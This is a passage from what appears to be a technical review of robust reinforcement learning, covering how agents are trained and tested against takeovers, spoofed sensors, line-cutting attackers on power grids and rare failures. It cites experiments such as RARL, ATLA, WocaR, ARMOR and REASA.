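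For mechanical faults, the designer can start from reliability data. If a motor runs for 10,000 hours on average before it fails, repairs take ten hours, and the agent acts once a second, then a failure begins on about one step in 36 million, but the motor is out of order on about one step in 1,000. Q(κ) can use only one of these numbers. With the smaller number, the agent practically ignores the fault. With the larger, it prepares for brief faults about every 17 minutes, although the real motor works for more than a year and then stops for ten hours. The model with separate rates for starting and ending a takeover can represent both how rarely the motor fails and how long it stays out of order.

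Klima and colleagues rely on expert judgement, which statisticians often combine with recorded data. *Bayesian distributionally robust variational inequalities* (2025), for instance, starts from a prior based on historical data, expert judgement or physical models, and updates it as observations arrive.

The simplest record is a period without incidents. If takeovers are independent and have probability κ per step, the chance of seeing none in n steps is (1 − κ)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when κ is about 3/n. Seeing no takeovers in n steps therefore rules out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three. About 130 steps without a takeover rule out a rate above 0.023, the threshold in the two-state example. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 steps.

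When some takeovers have occurred, or an expert already has an opinion, the Beta-Bernoulli update combines the evidence. The designer expresses the initial belief as a imaginary takeovers in a + b imaginary steps. After k real takeovers in n real steps, the average estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

How much an expert trusts their estimate of the attack rate matters as much as the estimate itself. An expert who believes the rate is 1 in 100, and trusts this as much as 100 steps of data, sets a = 1 and b = 99. Three takeovers in the next 100 steps then raise the estimate to 4/200, or 0.02. If the expert trusts the belief as much as 10,000 steps of data, the same three takeovers raise it only to 103/10,100, or 0.0102.

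Both calculations assume that takeovers are independent from one step to the next. If each takeover instead lasts 100 steps on average, an intruder who controls 2.3% of all steps breaks in about once every 4,300 steps. Ruling out such an intruder takes nearly 13,000 steps without a takeover, 100 times as many as the rule of three gives.

They also assume that the rate stays constant. Suppose an agent begins with a = b = 1 and works for 10,000 steps without a takeover, and then takeovers start to occur on one step in ten. Its estimate takes another 2,900 steps, including about 290 takeovers, to pass 0.023. Discarding old data would speed this up, but an agent that keeps only its last 1,000 steps can never confirm that the rate is below 0.003.

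### Attackers who respond to the policy

An intelligent attacker may adjust to the policy he observes, whereas a fault does not depend on what the designer believes about it. In a Stackelberg security game, the attacker sees the defender's plan before he acts and adjusts to it. Klima and colleagues mention that research on such games led to two systems now in use, ARMOR for security at Los Angeles airport and PROTECT for Coast Guard patrols.

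Suppose one patrol guards two terminals and stops any attack on the terminal where it is present. Otherwise, an attack does 90 points of damage at terminal A and 30 at terminal B. If the patrol is always at A, the attacker goes to B, and the records show no attacks on A. A scheduler who took the records as a forecast would move the patrol to B, and the next attack would do 90 points of damage at A. The best plan is to choose the patrol's location at random, with the patrol at A three quarters of the time and at B the rest. An attack on either terminal then does 22.5 points of damage on average, compared with 30 when the patrol is always at A. The scheduler finds this plan from the damage at each terminal, without any record of past attacks.

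An agent that estimates how often it is attacked can make the scheduler's mistake repeatedly. In the two-state example, suppose the intruder risks discovery with each takeover, so he attacks only if he can do more than 50 points of damage. He never attacks in the safe state and attacks on one step in ten in the risky one. The agent uses the Beta-Bernoulli estimate with a = b = 1 and chooses the risky state whenever the estimate is below the threshold of 1/44.

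While the agent is in the safe state it records no attacks, so its estimate of the attack rate falls until the agent moves to the risky state. After about ten decisions there, an attack raises the estimate and the agent returns to the safe state. Each attack keeps the estimate above the threshold a little longer than the last, until the cycle settles at one attack every 44 decisions, about 34 of them safe and ten risky. The agent then loses about 13.6 points per decision, compared with 12 if it had stayed safe. Its records show a steady attack rate of 1/44, but its own decision rule produces that figure, and more data would only increase its confidence in it.

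Klima and colleagues adopt only half of the Stackelberg assumption, because their attacker gets to act at random times. In the first 2018 paper, they leave for future work the case of a strategic attacker who chooses when to strike.

The guarantee for action-robust policies still holds against such an attacker if κ is an upper limit on his attack rate at any step, because it also covers every lower rate. A designer might derive that limit from the number of messages an intruder could forge before a security system locked him out. In the example, a limit of 0.1 keeps the agent in the safe state permanently, even though no attack ever occurs there. If the limit applies to the whole trip instead, an intruder who can seize only one move in 100 can still seize whichever one he chooses with certainty, so the agent would have to treat the number of moves he can still seize as part of the state.

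### Learning the uncertainty set from data

Other researchers have tried to replace the designer's guess with a calculation from data. They mostly study uncertainty about the environment's transitions, of which takeovers are a special case. In *Beyond Confidence Regions*, Petrik and Russell (2019) use a fixed log of transitions to find a policy and a lower bound on its return that holds with, say, 95% confidence. To obtain the bound, they build an uncertainty set of models from the log and compute the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set.

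The usual method draws a confidence region around the observed frequencies. If the log contains n examples of an action in a state, the region includes all distributions over next states whose probabilities differ from the frequencies by a total of at most

√( (2/n) log(SA 2^S / δ) )

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions and δ is the permitted chance of error. With 20 states, two actions, 95% confidence and 100 examples, the total is 0.64. The worst model can therefore redirect 32% of the probability to the worst state. Bringing this below 2.3%, the threshold in the two-state example, takes about 20,000 examples of every action in every state. The rule of three needed 130 steps because it concerns one kind of event at one rate, while this region has to cover every possible change in every state.

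Petrik and Russell reduce the set in two ways, the first of which is Bayesian. For each action in each state, this method starts from a Dirichlet prior, which extends the Beta-Bernoulli update to more than two outcomes, or from a more specific model. In one of their examples, the log contains three transitions to one state, two to another and five to a third. A uniform prior adds one to each count, so the estimated probabilities are 4/13, 3/13 and 6/13. The method then draws many possible distributions from the updated belief and finds the smallest region around their average that contains nearly all of them.

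The second method, RSVF, drops the requirement that the set of models contain the true one. A lower bound is valid as long as the worst model in the set is no better than the true model for the values the agent uses. RSVF computes a policy and checks this condition for its values. If the check fails, RSVF enlarges or moves the set and tries again.

In a test with a single decision, the bounds from the confidence regions and from the first Bayesian method were never too high, although 95% confidence permits this in one case in 20. RSVF's bounds were tighter, and were too high about as often as permitted. In two larger problems, one of them about controlling the growth of a species, none of the robust methods made any errors, so even RSVF was more cautious than it needed to be. The first Bayesian method improved greatly on the confidence regions when it had an informative prior, but only slightly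 in a standard test problem without one, so much of the result still depended on expert knowledge.

These sets also depend on the log containing the relevant events. To make the confidence regions less pessimistic in their comparison, Petrik and Russell treated any transition missing from the log as impossible, which would be dangerous for a system that nobody has attacked yet. A uniform Dirichlet prior is safer because, with 20 states and 100 examples, it gives every unseen transition an average probability of 1/120. But Derman and colleagues point out that both approaches assume one fixed environment. A longer log from an attack-free period shrinks the set around a model without attacks.

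Derman and colleagues' method, URBE, moves the centre of the set as the agent observes new transitions, but keeps the size fixed because recalculating it each time would take too much computation. URBE also adds a random bonus to each action's value. This bonus tends to be larger for actions the agent has rarely tried, so the agent keeps checking whether its pessimism is justified.

One test of URBE used a small world where one action always earned a reward of 0.14, while the others earned 1 with a probability that an adversary set to 0.001, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9 in turn. An agent with a fixed worst-case set always chose the 0.14 action, even when the others would have earned about six times as much on average. URBE adapted better than a similar explorer that made no allowance for an adversary.

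The version for larger problems uses a neural network and keeps the uncertainty set fixed, so only the bonus remains. It reached the goal in the Mars rover task, where the robust agent did not move. When the researchers lengthened the pole in a balancing task from 0.75 to 1.25 during training, the neural-network version regained the maximum reward and the robust agent did not. Both gains come from more exploration rather than a better estimate of the threat. More exploration also means more risk, which is acceptable in a simulator but less so in a power station.

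Recent methods still need assumptions of this kind. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) computes limits for each transition with the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact counterpart of the rule of three, and divides the permitted chance of error among the transitions. With 20 states and two actions, this raises the limit for an event that never occurred from about 3/n to about 10/n. The calculation assumes that the random disturbances are independent of one another and of the system's states and actions, which is false when an attacker waits for a critical moment. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds its sets around action values instead of transitions, using a distribution learned from a fixed dataset. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026), the size of the set is a "robustness budget" that someone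 must choose.

*Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) makes the agent's caution depend on how much it has seen. The agent keeps a Dirichlet belief about each transition and uses it to work out the range of values an action might have. Early on, it judges the action by a value near the bottom of the range. Later it moves up the range, especially for actions it has rarely tried. For a given position in the range, the caution shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so 100 times as much data reduces it to a tenth.

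Reducing caution as data accumulates suits an agent that is unsure about an unchanging environment, the problem Song and colleagues set out to solve. They distinguish the risk of acting on poor estimates, which more data reduces, from dangers in the environment itself. An attacker who has not yet struck is a danger of the second kind, but the agent's data look the same whether an attacker is waiting or there is none. If the attacker waits 10,000 steps before attacking, the agent will have a tenth of the caution it had after 100 steps.

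## Simulated robots, drones and power grids trained against an artificial attacker

In the grid worlds, an agent could find the most harmful action in a state by comparing a few table entries. A walking robot's actions can't all be listed in a table, because each motor accepts any force between two limits. Even if each motor had only ten settings, a simulated robot with six motors would have a million possible actions in every state. Designers of larger systems therefore usually train a second neural network, the attacker, to pick harmful actions, and let it act while the agent trains.

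Carrying out attacks in simulation also improves the agent's estimates of each action's value. A neural network's estimate may be far off for an action the agent has never tried. An agent that identifies the worst action without trying it relies on the lowest estimate, which may be an error rather than a real danger. When a simulated attack carries out that action, the agent can correct its estimate from the result.

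The attacker network searches for harmful attacks only within limits the designer sets, so training still depends on the designer's assumptions. The network may find attacks within those limits that the designer had not thought of, such as an unusually well-timed push.

### Training the agent and the attacker in turn

Pinto and colleagues introduced robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) in 2017. An attacker applies forces to a simulated robot and gains whatever reward the agent controlling it loses. The agent first trains against a fixed attacker, then the attacker trains against a fixed agent, and this cycle repeats until training ends. The aim is an agent that also copes with changes in mass or friction, which the attacker never makes.

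Within each phase the learner faces a single-agent problem, because its opponent behaves like part of the environment. Switching between phases causes the difficulty. Suppose the attacker pushes the robot to the left and the agent learns to lean right. The attacker then learns to push to the right, and the agent learns to lean left but loses the ability to resist the first push. This cycle can repeat without the agent ever learning to withstand both pushes. Designers can update one side more often than the other or freeze the attacker permanently, and the experiments below include examples of both.

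### Attacks on a robot's motors

Tessler and colleagues tested their two kinds of attack in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which agents learn to make jointed bodies walk, hop or balance. The replacement attacker occasionally takes over completely, while the blending attacker alters every command a little. When κ is 0.1 and the agent commands a force of 1 against the attacker's −1, the replacement attacker reverses the force on one step in ten, while the blending attacker reduces it to 0.8 on every step. The average force is 0.8 either way, but one full reversal may tip a robot over.

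The critic, agent and attacker networks learn together. The critic estimates the value of each action, assuming the attacks will continue. The agent's network learns to choose commands with higher estimates, while the attacker's learns to choose commands with lower ones. Tessler and colleagues eventually updated the agent ten times for each update of the replacement attacker, and once for each update of the blending attacker.

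Tessler and colleagues chose these settings on the Hopper, a one-legged robot. They trained five agents for each combination of five κ values from 0.01 to 0.2, four update ratios and three ways of exploring. They then ran each trained agent for 100 episodes with no attacker, on robots whose mass differed from the one in training. With the replacement attacker, agents did best when κ was between 0.1 and 0.15. Results with the blending attacker showed no clear pattern, and small changes to its settings could change them radically. This is a little surprising, because Tessler and colleagues had expected the blending attacker to be the better model of a heavier or lighter robot.

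Neither attacker changes the robot's mass, so a changed mass is an unseen disturbance. But Tessler and colleagues chose their settings by how well the Hopper performed with changed masses, so the Hopper results probably overstate how well the method works. The other robots provide a fairer test, because the researchers kept κ at 0.1 and reused the remaining settings without retuning them.

Tessler and colleagues varied the mass of those robots and also replaced the agent's commands with random ones at a range of rates. The assumption behind the replacement attacker covers these random commands if their rate is at most κ. They had compared this attacker to sudden pushes, but did not test such pushes. In most cases, agents trained with either attacker outperformed those trained with DDPG, the standard method on which both training methods were built.

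However, the agent trained with the replacement attacker did worse than the ordinary agent at balancing a pole on a cart. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen for the Hopper may not suit this task, or that an attacker with κ = 0.1 was too strong for the agent to learn it at all. How much a given κ hinders training seems to depend on the machine.

The agents trained against an attacker also often scored higher than the ordinary ones when nothing disturbed them. A robust policy cannot beat the best policy for undisturbed conditions, so the ordinary learner must have fallen short of that policy, and the attacker must have helped the agent get closer to it. The attacker may have helped by making the agent explore. On the Hopper, agents trained with the replacement attacker beat the ordinary learner even when they had no other source of exploration. The gain in undisturbed performance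 may therefore reflect the weaknesses of DDPG more than robustness.

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the attacks had to be carried out during training. They kept the attacker in the agent's calculations but let the agent alone choose the actions. This made little difference with the blending attacker, apart from a small loss of stability, but with the replacement attacker the improvement depended on carrying out the attacks. A likely reason is that a blended command stays close to the agent's own, so the critic can estimate its value from ordinary experience. A full replacement may be a command the agent would never give, which would leave the critic with no data on its result.

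The agent performed worse when the attacker received more updates than it did, although in theory the order of optimisation should not matter for the replacement attacker. This may be because the agent received fewer updates, or because a fast-learning attacker drove both towards a poor solution early on.

### Cutting lines in a power grid

Power grid operators already plan with a kind of prior over malfunctions, the N−1 rule, which requires a grid of N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. The rule lists the possible failures but gives them no probabilities, much as RoM-Q assumes that an attacker may seize any one node. A grid with 59 lines has 59 single-line failures to check, but 1,711 possible pairs and 32,509 sets of three. The rule doesn't cover a storm that brings down two lines on the same towers, or an intruder who cuts several lines at once.

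*Learning to Run a Power Network* is a series of contests in which entrants train agents to operate a simulated grid. When a line goes out of service, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload until the grid blacks out. The agent can prevent this by reconnecting lines at substations or changing the output of generators. The simulator takes lines out of service to imitate maintenance and environmental hazards, so the agents have met such losses before.

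Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, tested winning agents from two of the 2020 contests against three line-cutting opponents. One, proposed by the contest's designers, cuts a line at random. Another, from later work, is more likely to cut lines that carry a lot of power. Pan and colleagues trained the third, rewarding it for reducing the agent's reward. Each opponent could cut one line every 50 steps, or about every four hours of grid time at five minutes a step.

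The opponents could attack only about a sixth of the lines, and Pan and colleagues excluded from attack any line whose loss caused an immediate blackout. This is fair to the agent, because no agent could have survived losing those lines, but it also leaves out the lines an intruder would most like to find.

Even random cuts made the winning agents fail much sooner. On the grid with 59 lines, the winning agent from the Korean institute KAIST lasted an average of 738 out of 864 steps without attacks, 55 with random cuts and 35 with the trained attacker. The winner of the other contest, on its own grid, lasted all 864 steps without attacks, 104 with random cuts and 7 (little more than half an hour) with the trained attacker. In most runs the trained attacker needed only one cut.

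An attacker trained against one agent also harmed others. When the attacker trained against the KAIST agent was used on the agent that placed third in the same contest, that agent survived 98 steps instead of 451. The KAIST agent itself lasted only 18 steps against this attacker, although it was much better than the third-placed agent at running the grid without attacks. Pan and colleagues conclude that the attacker had learned which lines matter to the grid, rather than a quirk of one agent, and that keeping an agent's code secret would therefore not protect it.

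For the defence, they fixed each attacker and trained the KAIST agent against it. They did not use the alternating loop, citing earlier evidence that it converges slowly and may not add robustness. The agent first had 100 rounds of training without attacks to give it a reasonable policy, because learning was difficult from random settings. The table gives the average number of steps before a blackout.

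| Attacker used in training | No attack in the test | Random cuts | Cuts weighted by power | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 738 | 65 | 44 | 46 |
| Random cuts | 746 | 102 | 141 | 24 |
| Cuts weighted by power | 776 | 91 | 108 | 39 |
| Trained attacker | 864 | 308 | 419 | 333 |

Training against random line cuts gave modest protection against random cuts and none against the trained attacker. All three opponents cut the same kind of line at the same intervals and differ only in how they choose which one, so this is the mistake of assuming random targets described in the previous section. Preparing for the worst cuts when the actual cuts were random did no harm here, as the agent trained against the worst cuts lasted three times as long under random cuts as the agent trained against random ones.

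It also ran the grid better without attacks, and was the only agent to avoid a blackout in every test without them. The agents trained on random and weighted cuts had the same amount of additional training but improved much less, so additional training alone does not explain the result. Moving power away from overloaded lines seems to help in this grid whether or not an attacker cuts a line, whereas robustness in the cliff world meant a longer path.

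The protection is still limited. The best agent lasted 333 steps against the trained attacker, or about 28 hours out of three days, and it earned less reward under that attack than an agent that takes no action earns on an undisturbed grid. Pan and colleagues also left for later work the case where the attacker keeps learning as the agent improves.

### False readings, with a trained attacker

An attacker who tampers with an agent's sensors can choose among the actions that false readings would provoke, though this is not strictly a takeover. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, show that this can defeat an agent even in a small grid with exact action values. Their attacker can make the agent believe it is one square away from its true position. An agent with the best policy for accurate readings then repeatedly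 walks into a trap and never reaches the goal.

A policy that remembers past readings can almost eliminate the problem, because it can check each new reading against them. If an agent moves right and its next reading places it two squares to the left, the reading is probably false. Zhang and colleagues calculated a policy of this kind with only eight internal states, and it earned nearly the full reward against the same attacker.

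Their analysis explains why. When the agent's policy is fixed, choosing false readings is an ordinary decision problem, so any reinforcement learning method can train the attacker. The agent's problem is harder even against a fixed attacker, because the agent does not know its true state and its best action may depend on everything it has observed so far. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the agent an LSTM, a neural network that carries information from one step to the next. They trained the agent and the attacker in turn, on one batch of experience each, and called the method ATLA, for alternating training with learned adversaries.

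They tested it on four MuJoCo robots that earn reward mainly by moving forward. At every step, the attacker could shift each number in the robot's observation by up to a fixed amount ε, set between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the robot. After training, they exposed each agent to six types of attack, including hundreds of separate attackers, and reported its lowest score. The strongest attackers were trained against the finished agent but kept to the limits used in its training, so the agent had met this kind of attack before but not these particular attackers.

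When trained with PPO, a standard learning method, the simulated four-legged robot Ant scored 5,687 without attacks and −872 under the worst attack, which made it walk backwards. When trained with the full version of ATLA, it scored 5,359 without attacks and 3,765 under the worst attack.

That version combines the trained attacker, the memory and a smoothness penalty, which discourages the network from changing its action sharply when a reading changes slightly. With the attacker alone, ATLA did much worse. Its worst score on the Ant was 33, compared with 2,511 for an agent with only the smoothness penalty. The smoothness-only agent also scored higher on the other three robots, contrary to the paper's claim that the attacker alone won on two of the four. Memory helped only when combined with training under attack. An Ant agent with memory but no such training still fell to −513.

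### False readings, with an imagined attacker

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, return to imagined attacks. Their method, WocaR, trains the robot without an attacker and adds a second critic that estimates how badly the current policy would do under constant attack. Its target is

r + γ min Q(s′, a′)

where the minimum covers only the actions that a false reading within ε could provoke. Suppose the agent arrives in a state with three actions worth −10, −20 and −90, and normally takes the first. If a false reading could trick it into the second action but not the third, the state is worth −20. Q(κ) would instead average −10 and −90 according to the attack rate. WocaR needs no attack rate in this calculation because it assumes an attack at every step, but it does need ε.

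It is difficult to work out which actions a false reading could cause. WocaR does this by passing ranges of numbers through the policy network. If a network calculated a motor command as twice one reading minus another, and the attacker could move the readings within 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.4 to 0.6, the command would lie between 1.2 and 1.8. In a network with many layers, the calculated ranges become wider than the true ones, so the method allows for some actions that no attacker could cause, which makes its estimate too pessimistic. The estimate can also be too optimistic, because the critic is itself a neural network and therefore approximate, and the search for its lowest value may miss the true minimum.

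WocaR then changes the policy by raising the value of actions that do well under the imagined attack and by applying the smoothness penalty most strongly in states where the choice of action matters. It measures how much the choice matters by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. In the video game Pong, this gap is large when the ball is close to the agent's paddle.

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with ATLA and with PA-ATLA, a later version of ATLA with a stronger attacker. ATLA's attacker learns only from the agent's behaviour, while PA-ATLA's can also use the agent's neural network. In each cell of the table, the first score is under ATLA's attacker and the second is under PA-ATLA's, with the same ε for both.

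| Robot | ATLA | PA-ATLA | WocaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,772 / 1,232 | 1,529 / 2,521 | 2,390 / 2,579 |
| Walker2d | 3,663 / 1,224 | 3,450 / 2,248 | 3,770 / 2,722 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,058 / 2,576 | 4,872 / 3,840 | 5,365 / 4,269 |
| Ant | 3,765 / 220 | 3,694 / 2,986 | 3,822 / 3,164 |

The Ant trained with ATLA loses almost all its reward under the newer attacker, although that attacker stays within the limits ATLA was designed for. The attacker used in training had never found this attack. Training against one attacker can therefore leave an agent vulnerable to others with the same powers. Conversely, the Hopper trained with PA-ATLA does much worse under the older attacker than under the newer one it trained against.

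WocaR's design assumed both attackers, but it trained against neither. It has the highest score in every row, though its lead over PA-ATLA under the newer attacker is modest, from about 2% on the Hopper to 21% on the two-legged Walker2d. The PA-ATLA Walker hopped on one leg, while the WocaR Walker lowered its body. Liang and colleagues read the hopping as a sign that the PA-ATLA Walker had adapted too closely to its own attacker.

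The saving in training is clearer than the gain in score:

| Method | Hopper: hours | Hopper: million steps | Ant: hours | Ant: million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 5.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| PA-ATLA | 5.2 | 5.0 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| WocaR | 2.3 | 2.0 | 8.7 | 7.5 |

The gap in scores widened when Liang and colleagues stopped all three methods after the same number of training steps. Under the newer attacker, the Ant scored 3,164 with WocaR, 1,765 with PA-ATLA and −349 with ATLA. Liang and colleagues developed WocaR and ran the competing methods themselves.

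WocaR is the best evidence in this group that imagined attacks can work outside small grids. It seems to conflict with the test by Tessler and colleagues, in which training against an imagined replacement attacker was not enough. The results may differ because of how far each attack can move the agent's action. A small false reading usually leads to an action close to the one the agent would have taken, especially after smoothing, and the agent has plenty of experience of such actions. A takeover can produce any action. Liang and colleagues say that their method extends to takeovers if the minimum covers every action the attacker could force, but their experiments use false readings.

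An agent can lose much of its performance even under the kind of attack it was trained to withstand. Liang and colleagues also applied WocaR to four Atari video games in which the attacker could alter each pixel's brightness by up to 3 parts in 255. In RoadRunner, the agent's score fell by more than four fifths, from 44,156 without attacks to 8,239 under the strongest attack, though 8,239 was the best result of the methods tested. A limit on ε also excludes larger changes to a few readings, such as those caused by a sticker over part of a camera's view.

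### Drones with spoofed sensors

Attackers can falsify a drone's GPS position by many metres, or shake its gyroscope with sound. In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated quadcopter to cope with such attacks, then tested it on kinds it had not met. A software tool, rather than a trained attacker network, produced attacks on five sensors from a fixed set, such as a GPS error drifting by 1 to 20 metres for up to a minute.

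Training has two stages. In the first, a network called the teacher receives the drone's readings and information available only in simulation: which sensor is under attack, by how much and for how long. The teacher condenses these into 20 numbers and a measure of its uncertainty about them, and the agent learns to fly from that summary. In the second stage, another network, the student, learns to produce the same summary from the last 200 sets of readings alone. The finished drone carries only the student. The method uses a form of supervised learning instead of a contest with an attacker. Dash and colleagues report that the agent reached a given reward in about half the training steps that RARL needed.

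They first tested the methods against attacks they had been trained for, on all five sensors. A mission counted as complete if the drone finished within five metres of its goal. Depending on the sensor, ARMOR completed between 83% and 94% of its missions and RARL between 78% and 92%, and neither crashed. When the GPS error built up slowly enough to escape notice, ARMOR completed 81% and RARL 63%, and RARL crashed in 18% of flights. These slow errors stayed within the range of the attack menu, so they were variations on a known attack.

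For the unseen attacks, Dash and colleagues trained both methods on one sensor and tested them on another:

| Trained on | Tested on | RARL: completed / crashed | ARMOR: completed / crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | gyroscope | 0% / 60% | 60% / 0% |
| GPS | gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% / 75% | 50% / 10% |
| gyroscope | GPS | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |
| gyroscope | GPS and accelerometer | 5% / 80% | 55% / 8% |

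The attacks differ in pattern as well as target, as the GPS error drifts and the gyroscope error oscillates. When trained for gyroscope attacks, RARL had completed 78% of missions under them, so almost all of its protection was specific to the attack it had trained on. ARMOR's completion rate also fell, from 83% to 60%, but it kept the drone in the air.

Dash and colleagues credit the summary, which separates the drone's motion from the disturbance, and the uncertainty measure, which lets the agent fly differently when readings look unfamiliar. The history of readings may matter just as much. A position that drifts while the drone's speed and tilt stay constant is suspicious whatever the cause, and Zhang and colleagues found earlier that memory helps against false readings. The comparison with a version of ARMOR that has no encoder removes both the summary and the history, so it cannot show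 which of them is responsible for the benefit.

All the unseen attacks also leave the drone intact. Dash and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot tamper with the motors or the onboard software, so the drone always does what the agent commands. If a rotor lost power, the drone's sensor readings could still be accurate, but the agent's usual commands would no longer keep it level, and none of the training prepares the agent for that.

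## Experiments in which the agent learns from failures that occur

A designer who cannot list every attack and fault might let the agent learn from failures as they happen, but failures are usually too rare for this. If one occurs in every 1,000 episodes, an agent needs about 10,000 episodes to see ten. Klima and colleagues attacked their learners on 10% of steps, which gave them plenty of failures to learn from, but no operator would accept that rate in service. Researchers have tried several ways to deal with this shortage, and in all the experiments below the failures happened in simulators.

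### Making failures more common in training

With importance sampling, a simulator can produce extra failures without distorting the averages, because the learner weights each result by the event's true probability divided by its probability in the simulator. Suppose the simulator produces the failure in 1 of every 10 episodes instead of 1 of every 1,000, so that ten failures take about 100 episodes instead of about 10,000. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.001/0.1 = 0.01, and each ordinary episode gets 0.999/0.9, or about 1.11.

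If a failure naturally occurs in one of every 1,000 episodes and loses 1,000 points, and nothing else loses any, the true average loss is one point per episode. In the simulator, the agent fails in a tenth of episodes and counts each failure as a loss of 10 points, so the average is still one point, but the estimate is much steadier. After 1,000 episodes at the natural rate, the agent has a 37% chance of having seen no failure, in which case it estimates the loss as zero. After 1,000 episodes at the higher rate, its estimate will usually be between 0.8 and 1.2.

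The weights depend on the true failure rate, which the simulator cannot supply. Suppose a precaution loses the agent five points per episode. If failures occur once in 1,000 episodes, they lose it one point per episode on average, and the agent should skip the precaution. If they occur once in 100, they lose it ten, and the agent should take it. The simulated episodes look the same in both cases, so the designer has to enter the weight, 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The agent learns from experience what a failure does and how to recover from it, but it still relies on a prior for how often to expect one.

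Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, assume that the designer knows this rate and can change it in the simulator. They write the probability of moving to state s′ as

p(s′|s, a) = (1 − ε) f(s′|s, a) + ε g(s′|s)

where f describes normal operation, g describes what happens when the rare event strikes, and ε is its probability. The formula resembles the one for takeovers, with ε in place of κ, but g can lead to states that none of the agent's actions reach. These are the states that make support shift so difficult, and here the simulator takes the agent there. The event does not depend on the agent's action, so the model suits a broken cable better than an intruder who waits for a bad moment.

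Frank and colleagues developed REASA, which adjusts how often the simulator produces failures during learning to match the share of a state's value that comes from failures. If ordinary events account for 20 points of expected loss and failures for five, the simulator produces a failure on one step in five. They prove that the estimated values still converge to the correct ones.

The first test of REASA used random worlds with ten normal states and one rare state, which the agent entered on one step in 1,000. The rare event brought a large gain instead of a loss, because a rival method needed positive rewards. REASA produced more accurate estimates than ordinary temporal-difference learning, even though the ordinary learner took 2,300 steps for every one of REASA's. REASA nearly matched the rival method, which needs full knowledge of the world's probabilities.

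The larger test used a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. Each link failed about once in four years, for around 12 hours, and because the network had no spare routes, any failure cut some cities off. REASA raised the failure rate until each link failed about every 54 days. Its estimate of the network's value settled quickly, while the ordinary learner's fluctuated widely and took much longer to reach the same figure. Even a known failure rate is easy to get wrong. The paper gives the daily chance of at least one failure as 0.00896, but the network's nine links, each failing once in 1,460 days, give about 0.0062.

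In both tests, REASA only estimated the value of a fixed policy. The network planner learned how much its design would lose through failures, but not how to build a better network.

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) changes the policy as well. It alternates between improving the policy using weighted episodes and changing how often the simulator produces each condition, such as strong wind, so that the next policy update will be less noisy. The designer does not have to say which conditions matter.

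OFFER was tested on mountain car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In one episode in 100, the landscape shifted, which changed when the car should drive forwards or backwards, and all penalties became 1,000 times larger. If the car takes equally long to escape in both landscapes, the rare episodes account for 91% of the average penalty. An ordinary learner improved on the common landscape but made almost no progress on the rare one. OFFER learned to produce the rare landscape in about 80% of episodes, and its average penalty fell far below the ordinary learner's.

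Focusing on rare events slowed OFFER's progress on the common landscape. In a version where the car could not tell which landscape it was on, OFFER produced the rare one in about 90% of episodes but soon caught up on the common one, because the two were similar enough that what it learned on one applied to the other. OFFER also taught a simulated robot arm to avoid a wall that was usually far away but occasionally close, a task the ordinary learner failed.

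Ciosek and Whiteson did not test OFFER on conditions missing from the simulator. OFFER can identify a known type of wind that the agent needs to practice more, but it requires that wind's true probability to calculate the weights, and it cannot find types that nobody programmed.

The learning method also affects how much rarity matters. *Policy Search with Rare Significant Events* (2021) compares gradient-based learning, which includes OFFER, with a direct search over policies. The gradient-based learner did much worse as significant events became rarer, while the direct search was unaffected. The events there were chances to earn a reward, so the result may not apply to failures.

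### Learning from near misses

When a failure develops in stages, an agent can learn from sequences that end before the complete failure occurs. Suppose a failure has five stages, and at each one the trouble has a 1 in 10 chance of getting worse and otherwise clears up, so the whole sequence happens once in 100,000 attempts. Estimating this chance to within about 20% takes about 2.2 million attempts if an observer counts only complete sequences, but 5,000 steps if the observer records 1,000 steps from each stage, estimates the five chances separately and multiplies them.

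Temporal-difference learning does something similar by valuing each state by the states that follow it. Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, analyse a version that solves for all the state values at once. They compare it with averaging over complete episodes on a chain of states whose escape time grows exponentially with its length, although each step between neighbouring states stays fairly likely. Doubling the chain from 40 to 80 states raises their lower limit on the longest waiting times more than a hundredfold. The data that temporal-difference learning needs for a given relative accuracy grow at most with the cube of the number of states, so the same doubling raises the upper limit on data only eightfold.

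This saves observation time but does not necessarily reduce the number of failures. In the five-stage example, about 100 of the 1,000 steps recorded at the last stage end in failure, while the 2.2 million complete attempts would include only about 22 failures. The analysis by Cheng and Weare also assumes that recordings start from every state short of the event. That is possible in a simulator, but the operator of a power station would not repeatedly bring it close to failure to make recordings. Near misses also don't help with failures that have no earlier stages, such as when an excavator cuts a cable.

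### Searching for failures with weaker versions of the agent

Finding even one failure in a reliable agent can take longer than training it. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling from many starting poses. The trained agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 330,000 episodes without a fall, which is more than the agent's entire training took.

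To find failures, they used earlier versions of the same agent, which fell more often. They trained a neural network on the agent's training records to predict the chance of a fall from the starting pose and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew 10,000 poses, ran the agent only from the pose with the highest predicted chance of a fall, and repeated this until the agent fell. They used the same method for a simulated racing car, with track shapes in place of poses and collisions in place of falls. Each figure in the table is the median for five agents.

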